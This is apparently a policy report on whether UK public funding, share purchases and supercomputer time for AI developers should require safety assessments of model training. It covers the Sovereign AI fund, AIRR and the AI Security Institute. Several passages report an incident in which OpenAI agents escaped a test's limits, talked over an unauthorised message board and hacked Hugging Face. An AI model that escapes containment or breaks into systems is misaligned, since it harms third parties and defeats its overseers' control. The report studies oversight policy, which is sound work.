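# Should UK public funding and computing time for AI developers depend on a safety assessment of model training?

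## How the UK gives AI developers money, shares and computing time

The UK government buys shares in young AI companies, pays grants to some and lets others train models free of charge on national supercomputers. In this report, an award means money, a share purchase or supercomputer time that a UK public body provides to an AI developer. May public bodies legally make awards without first assessing the safety risks of the models, and should they? These questions need separate answers because an award can be legal but unwise.

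### Training, release and safety assessment

A current AI model is a long list of numbers, often many billions of them, that a computer uses to turn an input (a question, a photograph, a stretch of DNA) into an output. The numbers start out random. During training, the developer's software shows the model an example, measures how far its output is from the right one, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Many models then go through a second stage, in which they attempt tasks such as repairing a faulty program, and the software adjusts the numbers to make whatever led to a high score more likely. The developer chooses the data and the scoring, but discovers many of the resulting abilities and tendencies only by testing the model.

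All this takes computing power, or compute. Developers run the arithmetic on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Public bodies allocate supercomputer time in GPU-hours, and one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. A thousand chips running for a thousand hours (just under six weeks) use a million GPU-hours. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, or FLOP. The number of FLOP a developer gets from a GPU-hour depends on the chip and on how fully the developer's software uses it.

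Many developers use a model inside their own company, a stage called internal deployment, before they release it to customers or publish its weights (the numbers set during training) for anyone to download. A check at release comes too late to prevent harm that a model does during testing. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's agents (models that use other software to carry out tasks on their own) escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, raised the incident in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026).

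A safety assessment is a documented judgement, made before or during training, of the serious harms a model could cause and the measures against them. An assessor might ask what data the model will be trained on, whether the finished model could help someone make a pathogen or break into computers, who could steal it, and which test results would make the developer stop training. Before training starts there is no model to test, so the assessor has to rely on plans and experience with earlier models. A safety assessment differs from tests on a finished model and from an investor's ordinary checks on a company's accounts and contracts.

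### The channels

Most of the dispute concerns Sovereign AI, a government fund for British AI companies. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) launched it on 16 April 2026 with a budget of £500 million. DSIT's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* (2026) likened it to "a venture capital fund with the muscle of the state behind it". Venture capital funds buy shares in young companies, expecting a few large successes to pay for many failures. By December, Sovereign AI's home page listed the fund's size as more than £600 million, with single investments of £1 million to £10 million. In April the upper limit had been £20 million, according to Sovereign AI's *Our mission*. Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* states that the fund invests alongside private investors and on market terms.

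The unit's declared purpose is national capability. Leong (2025), a government whip in the Lords, wrote to the crossbench peer Baroness Kidron that the unit should give the country access to the most important AI, influence over how companies develop and deploy it and, "where necessary", control. The unit's official aims therefore include control over AI development, but Leong tied this to national interests, resilience and growth and did not mention the safety of models.

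Companies that the fund invests in also get visa decisions within a working day and an initial ten free visas for research staff, which a private investor cannot offer. The fund also pays for inputs to AI development through the Sovereign AI grants programme, in which companies, universities and consortia could apply for £1 million to £9 million to build datasets or automated laboratories. A larger programme of up to £160 million was to follow. Up to £180 million is also available through government contracts for new AI products.

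Computing time may matter more than any of these to a developer about to train a model. The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is the UK's publicly funded group of AI supercomputers. According to the OECD, its two main machines are Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Dawn at the University of Cambridge, with 1,024 Intel chips. Sovereign AI offers start-ups as much as one million free GPU-hours each on these machines. Six companies received time at the launch, and DSIT was then in talks with about 30 more.

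Recipients pay no cash for the offer, but several of the first six agreed to give the fund a right of first refusal, which lets it take up an investment in the company before outside investors do. The law firm Travers Smith presents this right as what the fund gets in return for the whole package of visas, compute and data.

Demand for computing time far exceeds supply. In about three months the fund received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI would supply about 48 million in a year if every chip ran day and night. The fund responded by doubling the share of AIRR time that it can give to start-ups. Sovereign AI's *Investment beyond the cash* (2026) promises a twenty-fold increase in AIRR capacity by 2030 and £250 million of credits for commercial cloud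 computing. Because the fund has to refuse most of the requested hours, it has room to choose its grounds for refusal.

Sovereign AI is one of several routes to public computing time. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, also offers it. UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026) invited companies and universities to apply for between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, out of a total of up to 8 million. The upper limit was higher than Sovereign AI's. Businesses had to bear part of their project's cost. The computing time could make up at most 70 per cent of that cost for a very small firm in early research, and the limit fell to 35 per cent for a medium-sized firm close to a product. A separate route, Rapid Access, gives small firms up to 20,000 GPU-hours for early product development.

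The British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank, invests public money indirectly. In September 2025 the government still planned for Sovereign AI to invest through the bank, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Unit* (2025). It later chose a different vehicle, and the bank now works alongside the fund. Travers Smith explains that the bank typically puts money into private investment funds, which then pick companies, whereas Sovereign AI picks companies itself. Public money can therefore reach a developer through a fund manager who takes no instructions from ministers or officials on the individual deal. A safety condition on that money would have to go into the bank's agreement with the fund manager.

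The smallest channel is for open-source developers, who publish their work for others to use and alter. On 10 June 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced compute worth over £500,000 for them (*New backing for open source AI builders*). *Open Source AI Builder Pack* (Alford, 2026) lists 160,000 GPU-hours of AIRR time, along with cash and technical support. The support goes to the strongest projects from one hackathon, a weekend event where developers built tools for public services and city infrastructure. Many of these projects probably adapt existing models. But if a developer publishes the weights of a new model (the numbers that determine how it behaves), nobody can recall the copies, so any assessment has to happen before publication.

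### From application to award

A small British company that wants a million GPU-hours to train a new model must first choose an application route. UKRI allows small and medium-sized firms to apply through Sovereign AI or the open access call, but will not consider the same applicant through both. The University of Bristol directs start-ups seeking time awarded by Sovereign AI to the fund's own page and criteria. The route a company chooses affects what it must write about ethics.

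Suppose it picks Sovereign AI. To be eligible it must show "substantive AI research and development activity in the United Kingdom", in the words of Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*. Its work should fall within the fund's focus areas: compute efficiency, next-generation models, health and life sciences, scientific discovery, trust and assurance, and dual-use systems, meaning those with both civil and military applications. Assessors then judge the application on four criteria:

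- strategic relevance to UK capability
- the company's pathway to growth
- technical quality and research ambition
- a material need for compute

DSIT gave the same four grounds, in slightly different words, for choosing the first six recipients. None of the four mentions harm. An assessor could consider safety under "technical quality", and a sensible one perhaps would, but the published criteria do not require it, even when a company trains a powerful model. Companies that sell safety products can win support, since "Trust, safety and assurance" is one of the fund's priority sectors and the fund has offered contracts for tools that reduce the risks of AI agents.

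If the same company applied through UKRI, it would face a fourth criterion: "ethical or responsible research and innovation considerations", and how the applicant will manage them. The *AIRR compute opportunity* page shows that an earlier AIRR call, with a deadline in December 2025, also included the ethics criterion. Public funders of the same supercomputer have thus asked applicants about ethics for at least a year without the scheme breaking down. But the call doesn't list which harms to consider, so an applicant might write a page on privacy and bias and never mention cyberattacks or a model that evades its developer's control. Other applicants score the answers through distributed peer review, in which each applicant marks up to five rival proposals from a different pool. UKRI then sorts the proposals into three tiers and settles some cases by lottery. Officials from UKRI and the responsible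 department make the final allocation.

Sovereign AI's next step is due diligence, the checks an investor makes before committing money. Most of what these checks cover is not public. When the fund advertised for a Managing Partner, it said the job would involve "designing a due diligence process in line with market best practice". In private markets, best practice usually means checking a company's finances, ownership, intellectual property and legal exposure. An investor may also ask about technical risks that threaten the investment. For grants, the fund aims to check eligibility and finish a due diligence screening within three working days of a first expression of interest. That is too little time to assess a large training run in detail, but these grants are for datasets and laboratories, and the fund may well take longer over shares or compute.

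The government buys shares through British Technology Investments Ltd (BTI), a company it owns. An independent Investment Committee takes "the vast majority" of investment decisions under authority from BTI's board, according to Narayan's written answer of 22 May 2026, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026). BTI's board may decide exceptional cases itself, and a separate Strategy Board oversees the programme. The Investment Committee also makes the final decision on grants. For computing time, DSIT described an open and competitive call and the grounds of assessment but did not name the person or board that approves each allocation.

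The member who put the question to Narayan had also asked what role ministers would play in approving individual investments, and Narayan's answer gave them none. The law firm Mishcon de Reya describes a committee that makes decisions free from political interference. Under this arrangement, ministers set the scheme's aims, budget and terms, and others choose the companies. A minister could therefore require safety assessments, at least for shares and grants, by changing the terms the committee applies, without approving individual deals.

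### Safety, legal compliance and copyright in the published terms

Sovereign AI addresses these matters in one sentence on its offer page. Companies that receive equity or AIRR time go through due diligence and "are expected to comply with all applicable laws ...". The September and December 2026 versions of the page have the same wording.

Copyright is the only law that the sentence names, for political reasons. Developers train many models on books, music and journalism, and members of both Houses have pressed ministers on whether public money supports unlicensed copying. Their questions are similar to this report's, but concern copyright instead of safety. On 20 April 2026 a peer asked whether the fund could make an equity or compute award without assessing whether a company's training complied with copyright law. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister, replied on 28 April without answering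 yes or no. She said that companies receiving equity investment "undergo due diligence before receiving funds or other support" and that the government expected them to obey the law (Parallel Parliament, *Sovereign AI Fund*, 2026). A companion question, on whether companies had to produce evidence such as licences from rightsholders as a condition of support, received the same reply.

In April the reference to due diligence covered companies receiving equity. In a further written answer on 22 May, Narayan extended it to all companies "supported through Sovereign AI", including those that receive only compute. On 1 June Baroness Kidron asked in the Lords whether the fund would refuse money to companies that train on unlicensed work abroad. Baroness Lloyd answered that recipients of compute must comply with copyright law "while undertaking that funded activity", according to Parallel Parliament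 (2026). Her reply covers work on the public machines but not what the company does elsewhere.

Expecting a company to obey the law is weaker than requiring it to show that it does. A requirement gives the funder a document to read before it pays, whereas a funder that only expects compliance can pay and wait for someone to complain. Ministers have committed themselves only to the expectation, even for copyright, which has a statute and an organised lobby behind it. The expectation is weaker still for safety, because "all applicable laws" covers the risks of training only if some law already deals with them.

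The offer page does not mention a safety assessment, dangerous capabilities or security against model theft, and it sets no conditions on what a company does with a model after training. Due diligence may still cover these things, since the criteria on the page only summarise what assessors do. ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains* reported at the launch that some of the fund's staff would come from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models. But the fund has published no requirement for a safety assessment, so an outsider cannot tell whether one took place for a given award, or how thorough it was.

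Anyone who logs in to the Isambard-AI supercomputer must also follow the University of Bristol's *Access Terms*, a contract between the university and the user's institution. These terms are stricter than the fund's single sentence. They forbid sending malicious software, breaching the system's security and using it for illegal or immoral purposes, such as terrorism, fraud and violence. Users must comply, where relevant, with the EU AI Act and "any UK laws directed to artificial intelligence", and must follow government guidance when running AI. For details of that guidance, the university refers them to the Office for AI, which the government merged into DSIT before abolishing DSIT.

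Other clauses concern national security. The user is responsible for complying with export controls, the National Security and Investment Act 2021 and the Trusted Research principles, which are guidance on protecting research from hostile states. The user also guarantees that its answers in any due diligence assessment are accurate, so a false answer breaches the contract. These clauses mainly cover who can access the machine and where data and results go, so a developer could comply with all of them and still train a model that is dangerous even if only its legitimate developer has access to it.

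The university can ask for information about a user's material, stop a running program to protect its legitimate interests, suspend access if it suspects a breach, and close the account of anyone whose activity there "poses a security risk to the System or any third party". That last power might cover a dangerous model that is still being trained, but the university would have to know about the danger first, and the main terms don't require users to report an alarming test result without being asked. UKRI can pause projects under its open access call to make way for higher priorities and urgent national needs. The university and UKRI therefore already have ways to stop a training run on a public machine, though they wrote these powers for other purposes.

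It is unclear how far the access terms bind the companies that Sovereign AI supports. The main terms do not mention Sovereign AI. The terms prohibit "any commercial use" of the system, require users to make results freely available and assume a UKRI grant unless the university agrees otherwise in writing. A start-up that trains a model to sell it can hardly comply. Either such companies have separate agreements, which would be the natural solution, or they work under terms that do not fit them.

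### Responsible departments and the AI Security Institute

DSIT ran most of this support until July 2026, when Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, abolished it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*. According to the official fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office. Science and innovation moved to an enlarged business ministry, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). Digital and online safety policy moved to the culture department.

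The new arrangement for AIRR is fairly clear, since BIST officials now share the final decisions with UKRI. It is less clear which department is responsible for Sovereign AI, because the fact sheet does not mention it. BIST is the most likely, since it handles investment in growing companies and leads the compute part of the fund's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. The government's model testers and the officials who allocate supercomputer time used to be in the same department but are now in separate ones, although Narayan, who attends cabinet, holds posts in both the Cabinet Office and BIST and so is responsible for both groups. If the fund wanted the institute's opinion on an applicant, it would probably have to ask another department.

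The AI Security Institute (AISI) began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed in 2025. Its researchers test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and study how well developers' safeguards hold. It has over a hundred technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). A minister told the Lords in June that AISI has early access to models and can test their risks (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*). That access depends on the developers' agreement. AISI has no regulatory powers, so it cannot demand a model, order changes to one or forbid a training run.

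Onwurah asked in September whether voluntary commitments from the leading companies were still enough after the Hugging Face incident, or whether the government was considering new statutory requirements. Narayan said in his October speech that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". A company that trains a model on a million free GPU-hours can currently refuse to show it to AISI, unless its award agreement requires it to.

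## The case for awards on commercial terms without a separate safety assessment

Ministers defend the present approach without denying that AI is dangerous. The Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) records that in July Narayan called existential harm from AI improbable but said he took it seriously because the damage would be so great. *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that by September he was more worried about cyberattacks, biochemical risks and models that go beyond their instructions. Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reports that he wants a middle way between "boomerism" and "doomerism". He and the fund's leaders have made the case for the present terms piecemeal, usually while answering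 other questions.

### Speed

At the fund's launch in April its chair, James Wise, described a deal that took three days. His team met the founders on Monday, did due diligence on Tuesday and decided on Wednesday, according to Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026). Wise is a partner at Balderton Capital, a venture capital firm, and he was answering other investors who expected a state fund to be slow. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, spoke at the same event. Kendall (2026), in *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, promised "the speed of VC, not the traditional pace of government" and complained that departments pass decisions back and forth among people who lack the right experience. The argument runs:

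1. Investors compete for the best young AI companies and often commit within days.
2. A founder with several offers will turn down an investor who is slower or asks for more.
3. A separate safety assessment would make the fund slower and its terms heavier.
4. So the fund should make the checks that a good private investor makes, and no others.

The fund's strategy follows this reasoning closely. Sovereign AI promises founders market terms and "delegated authority to match the speed of the market". Its spokesman, Michael Gaffney, said in EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* (2026) that it bases investment decisions on technical merit, commercial potential and strategic relevance.

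This argument is serious for shares in a company that several investors want, but much weaker for computing time. Few private investors can offer comparable computing time, and applicants already have to compete for it. A company could write a safety plan while waiting for its allocation. Even with shares, the fund could buy immediately and make the assessment a term of the contract, due before the company's first large training run. The terms would still be more demanding, but there would be almost no delay. The fund could settle much of this by publishing how long each compute award takes and how many share deals it has lost to faster or less demanding investors.

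### The kinds of company that receive awards

Narayan told the committee in July that Britain was not trying to spend "a huge amount of public money" on a frontier large language model, one of the most capable text-based systems. He preferred to back other kinds of AI, such as computer vision, drug discovery, mathematics and world models, which simulate an environment. This supports a second argument, that a safety assessment for every applicant would burden many harmless companies to catch very few dangerous ones. The worst dangers come from the largest general-purpose models, while most companies with awards make chips, software tools or scientific models with a narrow use.

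Many of the investments fit this description. According to EMEA Finance, Callosum builds AI infrastructure and Isomorphic Labs designs drugs. The fund has since bought stakes in chip companies (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*, 2026; Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026). A chip designer may never train a model that needs a safety assessment.

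Other investments don't fit. Ineffable Intelligence, led by the former DeepMind scientist David Silver, is building algorithms that learn by interacting with their surroundings instead of from a fixed dataset. Kendall said at the launch that the fund had also signed agreements with developers of agents that "learn and improve continuously from real world use". In November the fund invested in Agon, which makes autonomous defence systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026). A narrow purpose also doesn't guarantee safety, because a model that learns from DNA sequences could conceivably help someone design a pathogen as well as a treatment.

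This mixture of companies is a good reason for using a short screening form, so that the chip designer can be excused in five minutes, but not for excusing everybody. To know how many companies would need more than the form, an outsider would have to see what each recipient trains, on what data and with how much compute.

### Existing law and voluntary testing

A third argument is that a safety assessment at the time of an award would duplicate the work of other institutions. Narayan made this argument in February in evidence for the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Laws on privacy, equality and data protection apply to AI developers as they do to anyone else, and regulators mostly check compliance after release. Before release, AISI tests the models of large developers and helps to reduce the risks.

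Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, objected that Britain requires prior approval for medicines but not for AI. Narayan replied that AI was more like the internet than a medicine. When asked which regulators could block a system in advance, he mentioned the conditions on automated decision-making in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 and said that under many other regimes, checks happen afterwards.

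In July he defended voluntary testing more fully, telling the Business and Trade Committee that Britain was the only country outside the United States whose government could test the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. He said Britain had won that access through "capability, not statute", and he wanted to judge any switch to compulsory testing by whether it would preserve the access. He did not rule out a law. In October Narayan drew a parallel with early laws to protect children in factories, which achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed four inspectors with the expertise to enforce them.

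Charlie Maynard, an MP on the committee, doubted that the testing was good enough. He said AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and had only interim results for two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a shortened testing period. Narayan disputed this and offered the committee details of what he called a "pretty full set" of evaluations. Westminster Brief reported that a peer complained in the Lords that AISI had found ways around the safeguards on the same two models before launch and that Anthropic had launched them anyway. By September Narayan was telling Ahmed that "testing is good but clearly insufficient".

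Narayan's defence is less convincing for awards, because it concerns a few huge developers, mostly American, which could stop cooperating if Britain tried to compel them. A start-up asking for free compute has much less bargaining power, and the government could make access for AISI a term of the award without legislation. The factory inspectors are also an awkward precedent, because they had an Act of Parliament to enforce and AISI has none. It would help to know how many award recipients have let AISI test a model, and whether they did so before or after training.

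### Narayan's claim that Britain cannot build superintelligence

At the Labour Party conference in September, Narayan said that the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed human abilities in nearly all fields. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) reported his two reasons, which were that Britain lacks the power supply and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it "currently illegal" to develop a frontier large language model of the transformer type, the design behind today's chatbots. He was explaining why he would not legislate, and the government had already rejected a proposed ban, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. His claim also bears on awards, because if nobody can build the most dangerous systems in Britain, public money cannot help anyone build them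 here.

Lawyers who spoke to Breese did not accept the legal half of Narayan's claim. John Buyers of the law firm CMS said Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer may train on material it owns or has licensed. A developer that copies material without permission risks a civil claim from the owners but is unlikely to commit a crime. Buyers thought Narayan was in practice describing how hard and expensive it is to license enough material.

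The courts have not settled the matter either. Getty Images sued Stability AI, which developed an image generator, but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. The High Court then rejected its claim of secondary infringement because the model did not store copies of the pictures. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing, another law firm, knew of no leading case on training with copyright material.

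Even if Narayan were right about the law, copyright would be a poor safety rule. It protects the owners of text and pictures, so a developer with enough licences could train a dangerous model lawfully. It also places few limits on systems that learn mainly by trial and error. Ineffable Intelligence, in which the fund is a shareholder, is building this kind of system.

The claim about infrastructure is better supported, but the government is working to make it untrue. Narayan put Britain's data centre capacity at about 1.4 gigawatts and said he would like more. Breese compared this with official figures, which estimated capacity at 1.6 gigawatts in autumn 2024 and forecast 3.3 to 6.3 gigawatts by 2030. Two months before the conference, Narayan had told the Business and Trade Committee that new data centres were "foundational", that he had negotiated for 100,000 GPUs to come to Britain, and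 that faster planning and permits had helped bring in more than £28 billion of private investment.

Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, or whether 6 gigawatts would be enough. A model far short of superintelligence could still help someone break into a hospital's computers. It would be more useful to compare the largest training run that British machines could support, now and in 2030, with the runs that produced the models in which AISI has already found dangerous abilities.

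### British capacity as a means to safety

Ministers also argue that awards themselves make the country safer, because a state without important AI companies can only make requests of foreign ones. On this view, Britain needs its own companies, or at least products that others cannot do without. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, Kendall (2026) said that a country gains leverage by becoming "an indispensable partner", and called a pause in AI development "a double betrayal" of British talent and interests. According to Anglofuturism's *James Wise*, Wise defines sovereignty as "having enough power to mean no one can turn you off".

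Supporters of awards on commercial terms gained an example in June, when a peer told the Lords that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off Mythos and Fable for everyone who was not a US citizen. According to Westminster Brief, the minister replied that the models were by then unavailable worldwide. Narayan's evidence in July extended the argument to safety. Maynard quoted a government report that warned of "potentially even existential harms" and asked what response would be proportionate. Narayan's answer included investment in AI on a matching scale. If that is right, anything that discourages good applicants harms safety as well as growth.

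The weak step in this argument is the assumption that capacity brings influence. A second supplier of chips protects British users if a foreign government cuts off the first, but it does nothing to make a British model safe. In November 2025 *Navigating AI Sovereignty*, a policy paper from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, asked whether the government's approach would let Britain influence the AI systems that shape its future, and answered "not yet". The fund launched five months later, so that verdict may be out of date. But when Narayan explained in May how the government would judge the fund, the aims he listed, according to Parallel Parliament's record, were growing companies and anchoring them in the UK, attracting private capital and strengthening the wider industry. None of these is a measure of influence over how a company trains its models.

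On 30 November Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). An award agreement is one of the few documents in which his government could already bind a developer to such a principle. The argument from capacity would be much stronger if ministers could name one company that changed its training plans because the state was a shareholder or had supplied the compute.

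### Founders who might leave

Many British founders leave for the United States once their companies reach a certain size, according to EMEA Finance. Kendall addressed this at the launch, telling founders that they should never have to choose "between your ambition and your home". The fund also pays the legal fees of foreign-registered start-ups that become UK companies. If a safety assessment drove more founders out, they would train the same models abroad, beyond the reach of British officials. Those models could still reach the UK, since developers increasingly distribute capable ones openly across borders, as Narayan pointed out in October.

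But when the same people explain why companies leave, they blame a lack of money rather than safety checks. Wise told Anglofuturism that no British institution could have financed Anthropic's latest funding round of $65 billion, and that pension rules have kept British savings out of young companies. In June, Kendall promised legal reforms to steer institutional money towards British technology companies (Dina, 2026, *UK tech chief wants pension funds to back AI startups*).

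A condition on awards is also easier to avoid than a law, because a founder who dislikes it can raise private money and stay in London. Some founders might still leave. The best evidence on this would come from applicants who withdrew or moved abroad and could explain why, and from the costs that other public funders have measured.

### Calls for more money and fewer obstacles

Most outside pressure on ministers over sovereign AI is to spend more, sooner. In October the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister, urged the government to draw up an AI sovereignty plan. It warned that Britain could otherwise become a "high-value AI customer" (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*).

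Executives from BT, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Leonardo and other companies had asked for at least £20 billion over five years in public investment, procurement guarantees and co-investment, according to *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI* (Woollacott, 2026). That is at least £4 billion a year, eight times the fund's whole original budget. Their open letter, dated 30 September, also called for changes to planning law and energy policy, and a fast track for urgent government purchases of sovereign AI.

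The signatories have an interest in the answer. One of them, the AI developer Cosine, already has free computing time from the fund, and several others sell the infrastructure the money would buy. Their letter is good evidence of what the industry wants but weaker evidence that safety checks slow the industry down, because the delays it describes come from planning, power and procurement.

More money would also weaken the argument that awards go to small companies with narrow models. The executives asked the government to back British model development. In June Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, told the Lords that the institute could lead a team to train a national model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". The minister agreed to take the proposal to her department. If ministers accept either request, they will need to reassess how much harm a publicly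 funded model could do.

The government has so far increased spending on both companies and testing. The October package gave the fund another £60 million and AISI another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). AISI could use some of that money to examine models that the awards help create, if the recipients allow it.

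## The case for assessing safety before an award is made

There are four arguments that a public body should find out how dangerous a model could be before helping to create it, even if the fund must move fast and most of its companies are harmless. First, a state that pays for a model shares responsibility for the harm the model does. Second, the state can set safety terms by contract now, without an Act of Parliament. Third, some harms can happen before a model is released, when a release check would be too late. Fourth, ministers who warn that humans could lose control of AI ought to examine the AI they finance.

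### Who has asked for safety terms

Calls to attach safety terms specifically to Sovereign AI or AIRR awards are hard to find. The closest one predates the Sovereign AI fund. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, gave evidence to the Future of Compute Review, an inquiry into Britain's supercomputing needs that reported in 2023. It recommended that if the government set up a compute fund, larger amounts of compute should come with "additional review requirements". It was concerned about the risks from advanced systems that large amounts of compute make possible.

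The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, made a similar argument. It favoured the idea that large amounts of compute should bring large responsibility, but said that its proposals "need not even touch" most AI research and would cover only work on increasingly general, large-scale models at leading companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, has recommended exploring conditions on access to public compute, but its aim was to stop a few firms from capturing the value of public investment rather than to address safety.

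In Parliament, Baroness Kidron and others have pressed for conditions on awards, but those conditions concern copyright. Members who worry about dangerous models have mostly asked for rules that would apply to every developer. In a Commons debate that Iqbal Mohamed opened with help from the campaign group PauseAI, Anneliese Dodds called for an AI Bill with "mandatory ex-ante evaluations for frontier AI models", according to Westminster Brief. Baroness Berger has asked for independent testing before and after deployment. The case for assessing safety before an award therefore has to rely on premises from people who were arguing for other measures, and some of them might reject its conclusion.

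### A short form, a full assessment or a veto

The mildest version of the requirement is a short screening of every award. An applicant would state what it plans to train, what data and how much compute it would use, and what the finished model should be able to do.

A more demanding version adds a full safety assessment for large training projects. The funder would have to read the assessment before paying, but could still decide to pay. GovAI's proposal, under which scrutiny increases with the amount of compute, is close to this.

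In the strongest version, an assessor who judged the risk too high could veto the award, however good the commercial case. This is much weaker than a ban on training, because the company could still train the model with private money. But a veto requires somebody with the authority to overrule the Investment Committee. It also requires a line between acceptable and unacceptable risk, which Britain has not drawn. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, and the first is the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds.

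### Responsibility

Ineffable Intelligence is the clearest case. The British Business Bank calls it an "AI superintelligence company" and put $20 million into its $1.1 billion first funding round, and Sovereign AI invested a further sum. Taxpayers will share the profit if the company succeeds, but if one of its models causes a disaster, most of the victims will be people who had no say in the investment.

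The argument from responsibility rests on the ordinary moral rule that anyone who knowingly helps with a risky activity should first take reasonable care to find out how risky it is. Westminster Brief reports that Baroness Kidron relied on a similar rule in June when she objected to spending "taxpayers' money" on companies that train on unlicensed work. If the state should not pay for copyright infringement, it is hard to see why it may pay for a serious physical danger without first assessing it.

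Lord Hunt said in January that the companies developing superintelligence "do not know the outcome" and face no barriers to developing it (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). He wanted ministers to talk to other countries about safety controls and did not mention awards. But if developers cannot foresee the result, a funder has more reason to ask what they will do when something goes wrong.

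One reply is that funding a company does not make the bank an author of its models. Ineffable's researchers choose the training method and decide when to stop, and the bank's shareholding gives it no part in writing the software. The bank's announcement ends with a disclaimer that the deal does not imply "any endorsement, warranty or recommendation" by the government or the bank. The bank's $20 million was less than 2 per cent of a round that included Google and Nvidia, so the company would presumably have trained the same models without it.

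This reply refutes the claim that the state would be as much to blame as the developer, but the state still has a smaller duty to ask about safety before making an award. That duty depends on what the state could have foreseen and how much difference its support made, and a disclaimer changes neither. A small share of a large funding round makes little difference, whereas a million free GPU-hours may let a start-up train a model that it could not otherwise afford. The argument from responsibility is therefore stronger for computing time than for most share purchases. It justifies a veto only where the expected harm is so grave that no decent funder would contribute.

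### Leverage

A funder could require a safety assessment by changing its contracts before the next award, whereas a law on AI safety could take years. Ministers already accept the use of contracts to set conditions. When a peer asked in April what stopped companies from using AIRR to infringe copyright, Baroness Lloyd answered that "binding contractual and operational conditions" governed access, according to Parallel Parliament. The University of Bristol allows researchers to use Isambard-AI only for the project they described, and the grant terms in Isambard's *Schedule 1* require projects to meet "all applicable ethical, legal and regulatory requirements". The safety assessment could be added as a clause in the documents that recipients already sign.

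A safety condition on awards could also make up for the limits of voluntary cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that such cooperation does not guarantee that AISI can access new models before release or that companies disclose incidents. An award agreement could require both from the companies that sign it. This would be consistent with the government's aims. According to the Business and Trade Committee, Narayan told MPs in July that one test of sovereignty was "Can you shape this in the light of your values?" A submission to the compute review, *Future of compute review*, had already urged the government to understand and influence how developers use large-scale compute.

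The state has the most leverage over the companies that least need assessing. Firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, as the committee's MPs point out, and those firms do not need a British award. Among British companies, a start-up with no other source of compute will accept almost any reasonable term, but it is also unlikely to train anything very dangerous. Ineffable, which has raised $1.1 billion, could turn down the state's money if it disliked the conditions. Careless developers might do the same, leaving the fund to assess mainly developers who were already careful.

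Conditions on awards would therefore address only a small part of the national risk. They could still be worthwhile, because they need no legislation and the fund exists to help small companies become large ones. A founder may agree to an assessment of future training runs while the company has little bargaining power and little to hide. The fund, Sovereign AI, says on its home page, *Backing British AI Startups*, that it matches private investors' terms and adds "the unique powers of the British State". If that offer is as attractive as the fund believes, most founders will accept some paperwork to get it.

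Leverage is a poor argument for a veto, though, because a company that the fund refuses has signed nothing and so owes the state no access, incident reports or explanation. Someone who cares mainly about leverage might therefore prefer to fund a dangerous project on strict terms and watch it closely, even if concern about responsibility might lead others to refuse it. The right choice depends on whether the company could go ahead without the award and whether the funder would really suspend support when the terms required it.

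### Timing

Ministers usually describe AISI's work as a check before release. In January a minister told the Lords that the institute does the necessary tests "before any products are rolled out" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). But in a letter published by the House of Commons, Onwurah described how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test, after communicating through an unauthorised message board. She asked Narayan which reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether he thought they were adequate. *Guardrails for growth* treats weak controls on training, internal deployment and containment as a separate gap from the lack of safety evidence before release.

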